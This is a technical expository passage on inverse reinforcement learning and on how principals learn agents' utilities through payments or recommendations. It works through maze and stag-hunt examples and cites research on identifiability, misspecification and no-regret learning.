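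With arbitrary choice, an action the mouse never takes may be just as good as the ones it takes. If the mouse uses every optimal action, an unused action must be worse, and the reward function can be zero everywhere only if the mouse uses all three. If the mouse takes the first optimal action on the fixed list, the inference depends on the action's position. Waiting comes last, so a mouse that waits must strictly prefer waiting to the other two actions. Left comes first, so going left reveals no more than it does with arbitrary choice.

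Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the observer can always recover the full set of optimal policies if and only if the agent's rule is to use every optimal action. With the fixed list, for example, the mouse goes left both when *l* = *r* = 1 and *s* = 0, and when *l* = 1 and *r* = *s* = 0, but going right is also optimal only in the first case.

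However, an indifferent agent can behave optimally without taking all of its best actions, and a finite record cannot confirm that it takes them all. For example, a mouse that is indifferent between left and right but goes right only 1% of the time has an 82% chance of going left twenty times in a row.

Many different rewards satisfy even the strict inequalities. If *l* is 1, then *r* could be 0.9 and *s* could be 0, or the other way round. The mouse goes left in both cases, but if the observer closed the left door, the mouse would go right in the first case and wait in the second.

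### Picking one reward from the set

Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose, from all the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy much better than the alternatives. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a standard version. It maximises the sum over states of the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, minus a penalty for large rewards.

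Suppose the mouse always goes left and its rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The gap is the smaller of 10(*l* − *r*) and *l* − *s*. It reaches its maximum of 1 when *l* is 1, *s* is 0 and *r* is at most 0.9, and a small penalty then sets *r* to 0. This rules out rewards that are all zero, but only by assuming that the mouse is as far from indifferent as the limits allow. If *r* is really 0.9, the observer will wrongly conclude that, with the left door closed, the mouse would be indifferent between the right chamber and the box. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats a criticism from 2010 that margin methods require the demonstrated behaviour to beat every alternative by a fixed amount.

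The alternative is to keep the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, recommends this for a related problem, where an observer sees what a consumer buys at various prices. A set can still support predictions. If a mouse goes left, every reward that fits this choice implies that left would still be optimal if the right door were closed. Krishnamurthy excludes constant utility by assuming that consumers always want more of every good. This assumption is plausible for purchases, but no similar assumption applies to the rooms of a maze.

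### Noisy choice

Another common remedy assumes that the agent makes mistakes, and that it makes costly ones less often. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the total discounted reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. A higher β means fewer mistakes. (Quantal response applies a similar idea to games.)

Suppose β is 1 and the mouse goes left 60% of the time, goes right 30% and waits 10%. Going left is twice as common as going right, so their *Q* values differ by the logarithm of 2, about 0.69. That difference equals 9(*l* − *r*), so *l* exceeds *r* by about 0.08. Going left is six times as common as waiting, so their *Q* values differ by about 1.79. Waiting only delays the move left by a minute, so this difference equals 0.9(*l* − *s*), and *l* exceeds *s* by about 1.99.

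The observer now has exact differences in reward instead of inequalities, and can reject zero reward because it would make all three actions equally common. This precision comes entirely from the assumed link between how much reward a mistake loses and how often the agent makes it. If the agent makes no mistakes, as with a mouse that always goes left, the formula requires an infinitely large difference in reward.

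Maximum causal entropy is a closely related model that adds a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective, so the agent takes its own future randomness into account. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of the problem. It is appealing because it assumes no more regularity in behaviour than the data require but specifies exactly how rewards translate into choice frequencies.

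### Changes that behaviour does not reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function are undetectable even with unlimited data. It lets the reward depend on the current state, the action and the next state, which allows more such changes.

One of these changes, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each move. For example, let Φ be 10 for the left chamber and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, the mouse gets a bonus of 9 for entering the left chamber and loses 1 for every later minute there. If it stays indefinitely, the discounted losses total 9 at the moment of entry and cancel the bonus. Shaping changes the agent's total discounted reward only by an amount that depends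 on where it starts, so it is a form of strategic equivalence.

Another undetectable change is redistribution, which alters the rewards for particular outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same. Suppose the box also has a trapdoor that drops the mouse into either chamber with equal probability. Adding 2 to the reward for landing on the left and subtracting 2 from the reward for landing on the right makes the trapdoor no more or less appealing.

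| What the observer sees | Changes that remain undetectable |
|---|---|
| A policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Only the paths such a policy produces | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states it visits |
| A noisy policy with a known noise level | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy judgements of which of two path segments is better | Changes to the rewards for impossible moves |
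| The same judgements without noise | Changes to the rewards for impossible moves, changes of scale and, in some environments, other changes that preserve the order of rewards and keep zero at zero |

The last two rows show that noisy judgements reveal more than perfect ones, because how often one path is preferred to another shows how much better it is. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

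Shaping and redistribution never change how the agent ranks policies in the environment where the observer saw it. So if the noise model is right, the observer knows how the agent ranks all policies there. From optimal behaviour, the observer learns which policies are best but, except in special cases, not how the agent ranks the rest.

Recent work has extended these results. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that noisy choices identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to an added constant, if no shaping except a constant one would produce another state-only reward. The maze meets this condition because the three actions lead from the box to three different places. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of problems, including ones with continuous states and actions, the only undetectable changes to the reward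 are shaping and changes to the rewards for events that never occur. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula for all the rewards that fit a maximum-entropy policy and narrows them down by assuming that the reward is sparse or has low rank.

### Assuming the wrong choice rule

The observer may be wrong about how the agent chooses. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) call an assumption about the agent's behaviour robust to such an error if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stricter version requires the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly.

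The assumption that an agent uses every optimal action is not robust to any error. Under this assumption, each pattern of used actions corresponds to exactly one set of optimal actions. So if the agent follows a different rule, its pattern will differ for at least one reward, and the observer will infer the wrong set. For example, if the mouse is indifferent between left and right but always goes left, the observer wrongly concludes that *l* is greater than *r*.

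An observer who treats ties as arbitrary cannot make this mistake, because the weak inequalities hold for any optimal agent. The identified set therefore always contains the true reward, along with the reward function that is zero everywhere.

The Boltzmann model tolerates more error about how the agent behaves. It recovers the correct optimal policies if the agent takes every action with positive probability and its most frequent actions are exactly the optimal ones. But it ranks all policies correctly only if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, though the observer can be wrong about β.

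Suppose *l* is 1, *s* is 0 and *r* is −1, and the mouse takes its best action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 correctly infers that left is best. But right and wait are equally common, and waiting is only a short delay in the model, so the observer infers that *r* exceeds *s* by about 2.1. If the left door closed, the observer would expect the mouse to go right, but it would prefer to wait.

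In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate also consider models that are only slightly wrong. They prove that if choice frequencies vary continuously with the reward, a small error in the frequencies can lead to a completely wrong inference. For example, a mouse that very slightly prefers left behaves almost exactly like one that very slightly prefers right, so a small error can reverse the inferred preference. This is a worst case, and it matters less when the observer knows the agent has strong preferences.

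A wrong discount factor causes a similar problem. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct preferences, but their later paper proves that this is not guaranteed. Suppose the shaping in the maze were a thousand times larger, with a bonus of 9,000 and a charge of 1,000 a minute. At a discount factor of 0.9 these still cancel. At 0.89 the charges total only about 8,091, which leaves a gain of 909 for going left. The result depends on rewards with huge offsetting parts, so it is less of a concern for an observer who has good reason to exclude them.

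The observer cannot easily learn the choice rule from the same data either. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that a method that tries to learn the rule and the reward together by favouring simple explanations always leaves some unsatisfactory ones.

### Changing the environment

The observer would learn more by closing the left door than by watching the mouse go left another thousand times. Amin and Singh show that if the reward depends only on the state and is not constant, an observer who chooses the environments can learn it to any desired precision, except for its scale and any constant added to all the rewards. No environment can reveal those two things, or rule out a constant reward.

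In their method, the observer first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. The observer then offers a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. Suppose the left chamber is best, with a reward of 1, and the box is worst, with a reward of 0. The observer puts the mouse in the right chamber and offers it an even chance of spending the rest of its life in either of the other two. If it takes the gamble, *r* is at most 1/2. If it then refuses a gamble with only a 1/4 chance of the left chamber, *r* is at least 1/4. Ten such choices narrow *r* to a range about a thousandth wide. If the mouse is indifferent, either choice still gives a true inequality.

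With *d* states and a permitted error of ε, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, since the observer can test many states in the same environment. But the observer must be able to create arbitrary transition probabilities, which Amin and Singh consider unrealistic.

An experimenter who can only move walls can still learn a lot about an agent's rewards. Suppose the experimenter lengthens the left tunnel, which is no more pleasant than the box, and the mouse still goes left when the trip takes six extra minutes but goes right when it takes seven. At a discount factor of 0.9, the right chamber's advantage over the box is between 0.48 and 0.53 times the left chamber's. Wrongly assuming a factor of 0.8 would put the ratio between 0.21 and 0.26. The experimenter could also vary the agent's situation by paying it for particular actions.

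Amin and Singh tested this approach in simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The observer could choose where to put the walls. Even in the best of many single-maze analyses, the error on the worst square averaged more than 5, which is too large to distinguish the reward of 10 from the rewards of 1. For the multi-maze approach, they proposed choosing each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible in the worst case. They proved that this strategy needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible one to eliminate nearly as many candidates.

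Variety matters even more when rewards depend on the next state. If the trapdoor started leading to the left chamber three times out of four, the redistribution that used to cancel out would add 1 to the trapdoor's average reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that after learning in one environment, the observer may know essentially nothing about the expected reward of any action whose transition probabilities have changed. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that learning from several environments guarantees successful transfer when their transition matrices are linearly independent, even if the observer never fully identifies the reward.

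Which environments are used can matter as much as how many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same reward features but different layouts. Unlimited feedback in the first grid rules out every reward that unlimited feedback in the second rules out, and some others. A reward learned in the first grid therefore works in both, while one learned only in the second can fail in the first.

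## Learning utilities by paying agents

In the maze, the experimenter learned more by closing a door than by watching the mouse for longer. Payments are more flexible because they change an action's value by a known amount, which the principal can set as precisely as it likes. Zhang and colleagues work out how much a paying principal can learn about agents' utilities (their payoffs) and how fast. The first version of their paper, from March 2025, assumes that agents "may choose arbitrarily among their undominated actions" once repeated deletion has finished. The version accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, keeps only a second model, in which agents learn from experience, so the results on arbitrary choice come from the first version.

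The principal knows which actions each agent has and that every utility lies between 0 and 1, but nothing else about the utilities. In each round, it promises each agent a payment that depends on that agent's own action, then sees what everyone does.

### One agent

Suppose an agent has utilities of 0.7 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C. The principal first offers nothing, and the agent plays A, so A is best. To find how far B falls short of A, the principal then offers a payment for B alone. The shortfall is between 0 and 1, so the first offer is 0.5. B is now worth 0.9 and the agent takes it, which means the shortfall is at most 0.5. The next offer, 0.25, raises B to only 0.65, and the agent goes back to A, so the shortfall is at least 0.25. In this procedure, called binary search, each offer is the midpoint of the remaining range, so each choice the agent makes halves that range.

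| Offer | Payment for B | Agent plays | Shortfall of B | Payment for C | Agent plays | Shortfall of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | B | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | A | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | C | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.375 | B | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 | C | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.313 | B | 0.25 to 0.313 | 0.563 | A | 0.563 to 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.281 | A | 0.281 to 0.313 | 0.594 | A | 0.594 to 0.625 |

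Further offers converge on payments of 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C. With these payments and none for A, all three actions would be worth 0.7. The principal therefore records utilities of 0, −0.3 and −0.6, which are the true utilities minus 0.7. As before, the principal cannot learn an amount common to all the actions.

Now suppose B's utility is 0.45, so that the second offer creates an exact tie. The principal correctly concludes that the shortfall is at most 0.25 if the agent takes B, and at least 0.25 if it takes A. The true value is now at one end of the remaining range, and every later offer falls strictly to one side of it, so the agent has no more ties to break in this search. The range shrinks towards 0.25 from above or below, and the estimate is wrong by no more than the width at which the search stops, even if the agent broke the tie in order to mislead.

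Ties between unpaid actions cause no problems either. If A and B are equally good, the agent might switch between them when it turns down an offer for C, but the principal only needs to observe whether it takes C.

### Several agents

With more than one agent, the agents' beliefs make their utilities harder to learn. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) uses a version of the stag hunt, a standard coordination game in which two hunters separately decide what to hunt. The table shows one hunter's utilities, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

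| Hunter's action | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1 | 0 |
| Hare | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Each hunter does best by matching the other's action, so both stag and hare are rationalizable and each hunter may choose either. A hunter offered a payment for stag will refuse anything below 0.6 if sure that the other will hunt hare, but needs no payment if sure that the other will hunt stag. This belief may also change from round to round, so a binary search on the payment could end anywhere between 0 and 0.6 and would establish nothing definite about the utilities.

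The principal can remove this freedom by promising the other hunter 2 for hunting stag. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no action can beat another by more than 1 before payments. With the payment, hunting stag is better for the other hunter by at least 1, whatever anyone else does. The tested hunter then gets 1 from stag and 0.7 from hare, and binary search finds that a payment of 0.3 makes hare as good as stag. If the principal instead pays the other hunter to hunt hare, the search finds that stag requires a payment of 0.6 to match hare. Any payment above 1 would be enough to fix a rational agent's action, but the extra margin is useful when agents make mistakes.

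The tested hunter has to know about the other hunter's payment and trust them to take it, so the method needs two rounds of deletion but never more.

The principal learns the game only up to strategic equivalence, so it does not know whether the hunters would be happier with stags or with hares. For example, subtracting 0.5 from both utilities in the stag column would make hunting stag together worse than hunting hare together, without changing the gap within either column. In Yorulmaz and Başar's experiment, the principal tries to maximise the hunters' average utility, which it can do only because the experimenters told it which outcomes score well.

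### How many rounds and how much money

Suppose there are *n* agents and *M* possible combinations of their actions. The principal has to test every agent against every combination of the others' actions. If an agent has *m* actions, there are *M*/*m* such combinations, and each requires one unpaid round and *m* − 1 searches. That makes fewer than *M* searches per agent and fewer than *nM* in total. Each search takes about log₂(1/ε) offers to reach precision ε, so the number of rounds is at most on the order of *nM* log(1/ε).

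For example, three agents with four actions each can play 64 combinations of actions. Each agent faces 16 combinations of the others' actions, and each of those has three gaps to measure, so there are 144 gaps in total. Nine offers per gap bring every error below a thousandth, so the principal needs 1,296 offers and 48 unpaid rounds.

Zhang and colleagues count bits of information to show that no other method could do much better. Measuring a gap to within a thousandth takes about nine bits, so measuring all 144 gaps takes about 1,300 bits. In each round the principal sees one of 64 combinations, which conveys at most six bits, so it needs roughly 200 rounds whatever payments it chooses. In general, the lower bound is of order *nM* log(1/ε)/log *M*. Binary search needs more rounds than this bound because only the tested agent's yes or no carries information, while the agents who are held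 in place do exactly what the principal expects.

Both bounds grow in proportion to *M*, which is a serious restriction in large games. A game with ten agents and four actions each has about a million action combinations and nearly eight million gaps. This growth comes from the size of the game itself, since writing down the utilities would take just as many numbers.

A principal may care more about money than time. In the single-agent example, the principal pays only when the agent accepts an offer, and the five accepted offers in the table total about 2.56. With several agents, holding each of the others in place costs 2 per round, so the total payment is at most about 2*n* times the number of rounds.

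Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even a patient principal cannot spend much less. They add a gatekeeper agent to the game. If the gatekeeper closes the gate, everyone else gets 0 whatever they do, so their behaviour reveals nothing. The gatekeeper prefers the gate closed by a margin of 1, so the principal must pay at least 1 for every informative round. The total payment is therefore at least the number of rounds needed to learn the game without the gatekeeper.

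Using learned utilities can be much cheaper than learning them. Suppose the principal wants both hunters to hunt stag and can make payments depend on what both do. It promises 0.7 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Hunting stag while the other hunts hare now yields 0.7 instead of 0, so stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Both hunt stag, and the principal pays nothing. Zhang and colleagues credit Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz with showing in 2003 that a principal who knows the game can bring about any correlated equilibrium at no cost.

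### What an equilibrium assumption would add

Zhang and colleagues remark in the first version of their paper that assuming Nash equilibrium would be essentially equivalent for their purposes. This is right for their algorithm. Whenever the principal tests one hunter, the other has a dominant action. Unless there is a tie, the tested hunter has only one best response to it, so a single combination of actions survives deletion and is also the only Nash equilibrium. If there is a tie, both assumptions let the tested hunter take either action. The lower bound also carries over, because one combination of actions conveys at most log₂ *M* bits however the agents chose it. Assuming equilibrium could therefore save at most a factor of about log *M*.

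The equivalence would fail if the principal could see the agents' probabilities as well as their actions. The stag hunt has a third equilibrium, in which each hunter hunts stag with probability 2/3. This probability makes the other hunter indifferent because one of the gaps is twice the other. A principal who assumed the hunters were in equilibrium and saw this probability would learn the ratio of the gaps in a single unpaid round. The bit count would not apply, since an exact probability can carry any amount of information.

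It also fails for an observer who cannot pay. The observer could estimate the 2/3 from a long record of play, but could infer the ratio from that estimate only by assuming that the hunters' beliefs are correct. The two assumptions are equivalent only when the principal's payments leave the tested agent nothing to guess.

In adaptive incentive design, a planner learns agents' private costs while steering their choices, and the type of payment matters a great deal. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) considers agents who each choose a number, such as how much electricity to use. The planner charges or pays each agent a fixed rate per unit. The paper assumes that each agent's marginal cost is a polynomial in everyone's choices, with unknown coefficients, and that the agents always respond with a Nash equilibrium.

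At an equilibrium within the permitted range, each agent's marginal cost offsets its rate, so every round gives the planner one equation per agent. The planner fits the coefficients by least squares and alternates between rates that produce informative responses and rates that seem best so far. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that after *t* rounds the error in the coefficients is on the order of 1/√*t*, even with noisy observations.

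Their conditions guarantee a single equilibrium but not a single rationalizable outcome. The market with three firms and a constant unit cost of 0.4 satisfies them. If a planner paid each firm 0.2 per unit, equilibrium output would rise from 0.15 to 0.2 per firm, and the planner could infer the cost from that output. But under rationalizability, each firm could produce anything from 0 to 0.4 with the same payment. A per-unit payment changes what each firm wants to do without determining what it expects its rivals to do, whereas a payment of 2 for one particular action determines both.

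### Agents that learn from experience

The agents considered so far know their own utilities and one another's payments, and they respond to a new offer at once. The ICLR version of Zhang and colleagues' paper assumes much less. Its agents may not know their own utilities at first, and they may use any learning method that keeps their regret low. Analysts have also used this low-regret assumption to estimate bidders' values in advertising auctions.

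An agent's regret after *T* rounds is the total it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, minus what it earned. If the agent with utilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 plays A 90 times and B 10 times, its regret is 10 × 0.3 = 3. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret divided by *T* tends to zero or below, whatever the other agents and the principal do. A well-known example is multiplicative weights, which plays each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the total the action would have earned so far. Such algorithms typically keep regret below *C*√*T* for some constant *C*.

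Binary search fails with these agents because their choices depend on earlier payments as well as the current one. Suppose B is worth 0.3 less than A to the agent, and the principal pays 0.5 for B for 1,000 rounds. B gains 0.2 on A each round and builds up a lead of 200. When the principal lowers the payment to 0.25, A becomes better by 0.05 per round, so it needs 4,000 rounds to catch up. An agent using multiplicative weights keeps playing B for most of that time. The principal would wrongly conclude that B's shortfall is below 0.25, and binary search never goes back to correct a wrong step.

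An agent that reacts quickly causes a different problem. If it plays B for the first 1,000 rounds and A for the next 4,000, it earns 200 more than it would have by playing either action throughout, so its regret is −200. It could then play the worse action for another 4,000 rounds without its regret rising above zero, so the no-regret guarantee doesn't restrict what it does in those rounds.

### Playing against the agent

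Zhang and colleagues replace the search with a zero-sum game. The principal tries to minimize the sum of the agent's utility and payment, while the agent tries to maximize it. The payments must stay between 0 and 2 and average 1 across the actions, so the principal can lower one payment only by raising another.

The principal starts by paying 1 for every action. After each round, it slightly lowers the payment for the action the agent played and raises the others to keep the average across actions at 1. At the end, it estimates each action's utility as the negative of that action's average payment over all rounds.

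Suppose the agent with utilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 always takes the action with the highest total of utility and payment. After each round, the principal deducts 0.1 from the payment for that action and then adds a third of 0.1 to each of the three payments. The totals start at 1.7, 1.4 and 1.1, so the agent plays A. After three rounds the payments are 0.8, 1.1 and 1.1, and A and B are tied at 1.5. If the agent then divides the next six rounds equally between A and B, the payments reach 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, and all three totals are 1.4. The other two payments exceed A's by 0.3 and 0.6, as in the binary search.

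A real no-regret agent lags behind, so the payments swing around these values instead of settling, but their averages still converge because both the principal's rule and the agent have low regret. The principal could have paid 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 throughout, which would have given the agent exactly 1.4 whatever it played. Since the principal's rule has low regret, the agent's average total is at most slightly above 1.4. Since the agent also has low regret, none of the three actions can have averaged much more than the agent earned. So no action's average total is far above 1.4, and because the mean of the three averages is exactly 1.4, none can be far below it. The agent's memory does not matter, since the argument uses only totals over the whole period. The principal can follow its rule without knowing the utilities, because it adjusts the payments using only what the agent played.

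Under both guarantees, the average error is proportional to 1/√*T*, so reaching precision ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many rounds, while binary search with a rational agent would need only three or four more offers per gap.

Some of these extra rounds are unavoidable. An agent that acted as if its utilities differed from the true ones by ε would lose at most about ε per round. If that loss fits within the regret the model allows, no principal can distinguish this agent from one that really has those utilities. Zhang and colleagues deduce that learning takes at least *C*²/4ε² rounds. With *C* = 1 and a precision of ε = 0.01, this is 2,500 rounds, compared with 13 for binary search on a rational agent with three actions.

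### Signals and fresh starts

With several no-regret agents, the principal also sends each of them a private signal, and the model assumes that an agent has low regret for each signal separately. The agents who have to stay in place receive a signal that names an action and a payment of 2 for playing it. Every departure costs such an agent at least 1 and adds at least 1 to its regret, so there can be at most *C*√*T* departures for each signal. The agent under test receives a special signal of its own. Without signals, an agent whose turn came late might already have built up a large negative regret, and its behaviour could then mean anything. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether payments alone would be enough. (Later research asks the opposite question, whether a principal could learn from recommendations without payments.)

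Signals can also make binary search work, because a new signal for every offer stops the old offers from influencing the agent. Zhang and colleagues mention this option but prefer their contest, which needs no signals when there is only one agent and which they expected to be faster by a factor of log(1/ε).

Yorulmaz and Başar show that a careful search avoids the extra factor. An agent offered a payment close to the true shortfall may divide its play between two actions for a long time, so a single offer at the midpoint might be inconclusive. They therefore test two payments, one on each side of the midpoint, which are 0.25 and 0.75 if the range is 0 to 1. When the true shortfall is 0.3, the test at 0.25 may be inconclusive, but at 0.75 the agent has to play the paid action at least three quarters of the time. At least one of the two payments is always far enough from the true shortfall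 to give a clear answer.

Since the agent makes mistakes, the principal allows a margin for error. With *C* equal to 1, each of the first two tests lasts 256 rounds, and a clear answer at 0.75 reduces the range to between 0 and about 0.83. Later tests have to be longer because they distinguish smaller differences. Their lengths grow so fast that the last few tests account for most of the rounds, so the total is proportional to 1/ε², with no extra logarithmic factor. With several agents, the total grows only in proportion to *M*, whereas the earlier bound grew with a higher power of *M*.

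This method requires agents to treat every new signal as a fresh start. A programmer could build software that does this, but a person would probably remember the previous offers, however the principal labeled the next one.

Yorulmaz and Başar also extend the method to games with several moves, such as poker, where the principal sees only the moves players actually make, not what they would have done in other positions. The principal therefore pays players according to the path the game takes and measures how much each move is worth from a given position onwards. Positions that players rarely reach take more rounds to study. If play reaches a position one time in ten instead of every time, the number of rounds needed for the guarantee rises a hundredfold.

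Finally, they combine learning with steering, so the principal guides the agents towards its preferred equilibrium while still learning their utilities. The average payment tends to zero, but the bound on it shrinks slowly, taking 256 times as many rounds to halve, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their simulated stag hunt, the hunters soon learned to follow the principal's recommendations, but the principal took longer to concentrate those recommendations on hunting the stag together.

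### No regret does not mean rationalizable

An agent can have no regret while playing only strictly dominated actions. Suppose an opponent alternates between L and R. Action A gives the agent 0.9 against L and 0 against R, and B gives 0 against L and 0.9 against R. The agent also has improved versions of both, which always give 0.1 more. If it plays A against every L and B against every R, it averages 0.9. It has no regret because no single action played throughout would have averaged more than 0.55.

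*Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem with low-regret agents. When all agents have low regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by ignoring the mediator and always playing one fixed action. Such an equilibrium can consist entirely of dominated actions, unlike an exact Nash or correlated equilibrium.

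The reverse implication fails too. If one hunter hunts stags every day while the other hunts hares, the first hunter makes a rationalizable choice each time, but that hunter's regret grows by 0.6 a day. So neither model is a weaker form of the other, and results for one do not automatically apply to the other. A payment of 2 works in both models because it makes one action better than every alternative in every case, so no pattern of play can make up for departing from that action.

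Many standard algorithms eventually abandon dominated actions. Wu, Xu and Yao (2022) show in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* how slow these algorithms can be when deletion takes many rounds. In their game, two players each choose a number from 1 to *K*. The first player earns its own number if it is at most one more than the second player's. The second earns its own number if it is no higher than the first player's. A player whose number is too high receives a large penalty.

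The number 1 is dominated for the first player, because 2 is always safe. Once the first player stops choosing 1, the second can also move safely up to 2, which lets the first move to 3. Deletion continues this way until both choose *K*, the best outcome for both. Wu and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty, a broad family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights can take exponentially long to reach *K*. With probability at least 1/4, one of the players does not choose *K* during the first 3^(*K* − 2) rounds, which is about 387 million rounds when there are 20 numbers.

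The cause is the same memory that makes binary search fail. Each number looks good while the other player stays low, and it builds up a large score. When the number becomes the worse choice, the algorithm keeps choosing it for a period proportional to the time already elapsed. Each further step multiplies the waiting time.

No swap regret is a stronger guarantee that also compares an agent's earnings with what it would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. This would rule out the agent that kept playing A and B. Play then approaches a correlated equilibrium, and this game has only one, in which both players choose *K*. But approximate equilibria can be very different from exact ones. Wu and colleagues describe play in the game with ten numbers and a penalty of 10 where no player could gain more than a billionth by deviating, yet the players never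 both choose 10, and they earn at most half of what they could.

Their remedy is an algorithm that gives less weight to old payoffs as time passes. If all players use it, the number of rounds needed to remove every iteratively dominated action grows only polynomially. Wang and colleagues point out that the algorithm loses its regret guarantee. They designed others that combine efficient elimination with a regret guarantee and need fewer observations.

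Anyone who watched two such learners for 100 million rounds and assumed their play was rationalizable could therefore be badly wrong about their utilities. A principal who pays the agents is better placed, because the payments make the desired action dominant directly, without a long wait for dominated actions to be eliminated one after another.

### Where the method can fail

The principal can only pay for actions it knows about and can distinguish. If "hare" covers two ways of hunting, one more pleasant than the other, the principal measures the better one and never learns that the other exists.

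The limits on utilities also matter, because a payment of 2 would not keep a hunter hunting hares if doing so lowered its utility by 5. The principal would notice the refusal and could raise the payment. A more difficult case arises when the held hunter happens to comply for other reasons but the tested hunter doubts that it will. The principal is then mistaken about which belief the tested hunter is responding to.

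Payments also have to add to utility at a known rate. An agent that cares half as much about money as assumed will need twice the payment to switch, so its utility gaps will look twice as large. The principal can still predict how the agent will choose when offered further payments, but cannot conclude from the larger gaps that this agent cares more about the outcome than another agent does.

The most serious limit is that agents who realise that the principal is learning from them can gain by misleading it. In the first search, B's true shortfall is 0.3. The agent accepts offers of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.313 for B, gaining about 0.29 in total compared with playing A. If it instead acts as if the shortfall were 0.7, it refuses 0.5, and the principal raises the offer to 0.75, which it accepts. It then refuses 0.625 and 0.688 and accepts 0.719. The two payments it accepts leave it about 0.87 better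 off than playing A, three times the gain from honest choices, and the principal wrongly concludes that the shortfall is about 0.7.

The agent loses 0.2 in the first round by telling this lie and gains only in later rounds, so an impatient agent would not tell it. With a discount factor of 0.4, for instance, honest choices are worth slightly more. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies a principal who knows neither the rewards nor the discount factor of a forward-looking agent. To learn reliably, the principal has to design its offers so that the agent does best by reporting as if only the current round mattered. Zhang and colleagues assume that rational agents behave this way.

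## Learning utilities from responses to recommendations

A promised payment can make an agent's choice predictable, but many mediators cannot pay the agents they deal with. A navigation service, for example, can only suggest routes and see which ones drivers take. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026) find that a mediator in this position may never learn some of the utilities of perfectly rational agents, but can learn almost everything about the utilities of agents who sometimes choose a second-best action.

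### How a recommendation creates a belief

In each round the mediator announces probabilities and sends out private recommendations, as in a correlated equilibrium, except that agents may do better by disobeying. Take the agent who chooses among A, B and C while an opponent chooses L or R. The agent's payoffs against L and R are (3, 0) for A, (2, 2) for B and (0, 3) for C. Suppose the mediator draws A with L 30% of the time, A with R 20%, C with L 10% and C with R 40%. If the agent hears "A", the probability that the opponent heard "R" is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. B is the best response to that belief, so the agent plays B instead. If the agent hears "C", the probability is 0.8, and the agent obeys.

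By changing the announced probabilities, the mediator can give the agent any belief and watch the response.

The method works only if the agent expects the opponent to follow the mediator's recommendations, as Alanqary and colleagues assume in their model. This expectation is correct when the announced probabilities form a correlated equilibrium, because everyone then obeys. But a mediator who is still learning will often recommend actions that agents refuse. If L is dominant for the opponent, an agent who knows this expects L whatever the mediator announces. The agent keeps playing A, and the mediator mistakes this for a response to a belief of 0.8. Payments avoid the problem because they give the opponent a reason to do what the agent expects.

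### Two models of the response

In the best-response model, the agent plays an action with the highest expected payoff and picks uniformly at random if several tie. A mediator who repeats the same announcement therefore eventually sees every tied action.

In quantal response models, agents choose better actions more often but do not always choose the best one. The usual version gives every action a positive probability. Alanqary and colleagues instead treat the recommended action as a reference point and allow only deviations that do not lower the agent's expected payoff. Suppose the mediator always recommends A. Then A has weight 1, an alternative that raises the expected payoff by *g* has weight exp(β*g*), and one that lowers it has weight 0. The agent plays each action with probability proportional to its weight, and a higher β again means fewer mistakes.

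For example, if the probability of R is 0.52, the expected payoffs are 1.44 for A, 2 for B and 1.56 for C. With β equal to 1, the agent plays A about 26% of the time, B 45% and C 29%. The mediator does not know β, so it ignores these frequencies and records only which actions occur. This record would be useless under the usual version of quantal response, where every action eventually occurs whatever the utilities are.

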